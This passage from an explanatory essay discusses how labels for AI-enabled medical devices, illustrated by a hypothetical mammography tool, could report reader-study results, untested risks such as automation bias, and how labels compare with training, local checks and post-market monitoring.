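The share of users who do worse is even harder to estimate, because each user's gain is the difference between two scores and chance affects both. With 40 radiologists, the share could be anywhere from almost zero to 25%. With 100, the range would still be about 3% to 21%. Keeping 40 radiologists but doubling the number of cases would narrow the range by about as much.

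The range "82% to 92%" therefore looks more precise than it is. The manufacturer should use round numbers and state on the label what the study couldn't determine, as the sample label does for the share of radiologists who do worse. Leaving out the range would be more misleading, because readers could assume that every radiologist can expect the average of 87%. The manufacturer could also publish an anonymous chart with one dot for each radiologist, so that buyers could see the raw spread.

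Cost is a more serious problem. Forty radiologists who read 300 mammograms twice make 24,000 readings. At a minute each, that is 400 hours of specialists' time. Finding enough of the software's mistakes would add to the cost. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly judged rules for generative AI devices could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, and the same could be true here.

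But a small company could measure only the average fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong. The precision of that estimate depends heavily on how many of the AI's mistakes the study includes, and 15 radiologists would probably be enough to detect a fall as large as ExampleMark's 20 points. The company could publish the average, which is arguably the most useful figure for clinicians, and state that it had not established a range between users. Many manufacturers already run reader studies to get clearance, so the extra cost would mainly be for including more cases that the software gets wrong.

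### Risks the study did not cover

The last row of the sample is the hardest to write, because no study can test everything. A guide published in NEJM AI by Rebecca Mathias, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues could help. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidance and research on medical AI, and consulted experts in clinical practice, regulation and human factors. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes the seven risks they identified:

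- users misunderstand the output, partly because the system is opaque
- users trust the system too much or too little
- automation bias leads them to accept its errors
- they lose skills
- the technology causes them stress
- they start using the device for purposes beyond the intended one
- they make mistakes after the system changes or when it switches between modes

A manufacturer could go through this list and record which risks it had tested. ExampleMark's study measured automation bias and how radiologists responded to correct marks. It provided no evidence on stress or loss of skill, because nobody used the software for long enough, and none on the effects of an update. A buyer might reasonably worry more about one of these untested risks than about any the study measured.

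The guide is for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their devices, and it covers much more than labels. For example, it recommends making clear which tasks belong to the human and which to the system, and providing a safe fallback if the system fails. It has not yet been tried in practice, but the researchers plan to test the recommendations in pilot projects with actual devices.

Several of these risks also make a label's figures go out of date. In the US hospital system that introduced AI for blood clots, radiologists rejected its findings much less often by the second year. A study of new users would have overestimated how often experienced ones reject the AI's advice. Gerke proposes "dynamic" labels for software that keeps learning, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that predetermined change control plans include labelling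 or notification requirements for changes to a device. But neither measure would prompt an update if users' behaviour changed while the software stayed the same. The label should give the date of the study and how long its participants had used the device. A regulator could also require new figures after, say, two years.

### Labels compared with training, local checks and monitoring

Unlike a label, mandatory training reaches clinicians who would never open the instructions, and it lets them practise on the AI's mistakes instead of reading about them. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, on LLM health applications, recommends training that helps users think critically about a model's output. But a hospital has to repeat the training for new and temporary staff, and the trainer needs to know which mistakes users tend to miss. For ExampleMark,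 that information is on the label. Training and labels therefore complement each other, although a regulator that could require only one for a high-risk device should probably choose training on the specific tool.

Local checks can show how a device performs in a particular hospital, which no manufacturer can do. The American Medical Association, a professional body for US doctors, has published a checklist for this purpose. Its *AI tool evaluation guide* tells doctors to define who will use a tool and where, compare the tool's training data with their own patients, and ask about plans for monitoring.

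A good label would make these checks more useful. Suppose a hospital runs ExampleMark on its own past cancers. On the label's figures, radiologists gain 6 points on cancers that the software marks and lose 20 on those it misses, so they would find fewer cancers overall than they would without it if it marked less than about 77% of them. If the hospital found that the software marked only 70%, it would have a good reason not to buy it, or to ask the manufacturer to adjust it. Without the label, the hospital would know the software's sensitivity but not the 77% threshold.

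Testing a hospital's own radiologists is harder than estimating the spread among radiologists in general, because the hospital needs a fairly reliable result for each person. Even if all six radiologists in a department each read 300 mammograms twice, chance would typically move each person's measured gain by about 4 points. The department might discover that someone had a serious problem with the software, but it couldn't rank the others with any confidence. Few small hospitals would have time for even this much testing.

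Only monitoring, among these measures, can track changes in users' habits. At Duke, the sepsis team paired its Model Facts sheet with interviews, group discussions and a way for users to send written comments through the application. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, a committee of administrators, doctors and nurses also oversaw the program's performance. Mathias and colleagues recommend watching for misuse and over-reliance after a device goes on sale.

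Incident reports are unlikely to be enough, for the reasons given earlier. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of safety reports in which only 4% were near misses, where a user recognised the danger and stepped in. Problems with how people used the devices were proportionally more common in the events that harmed patients, so these problems warrant more active monitoring than incident reporting.

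Monitoring starts only after a hospital has bought the device and started using it on patients, so it can't replace the figures on the label, but it could improve them. If 50 hospitals recorded ExampleMark's output, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis, the manufacturer would soon have data on several hundred radiologists, far more than it could afford to recruit for a reader study. The next version of the label could then include figures for trainees, busy shifts and a second year of use.
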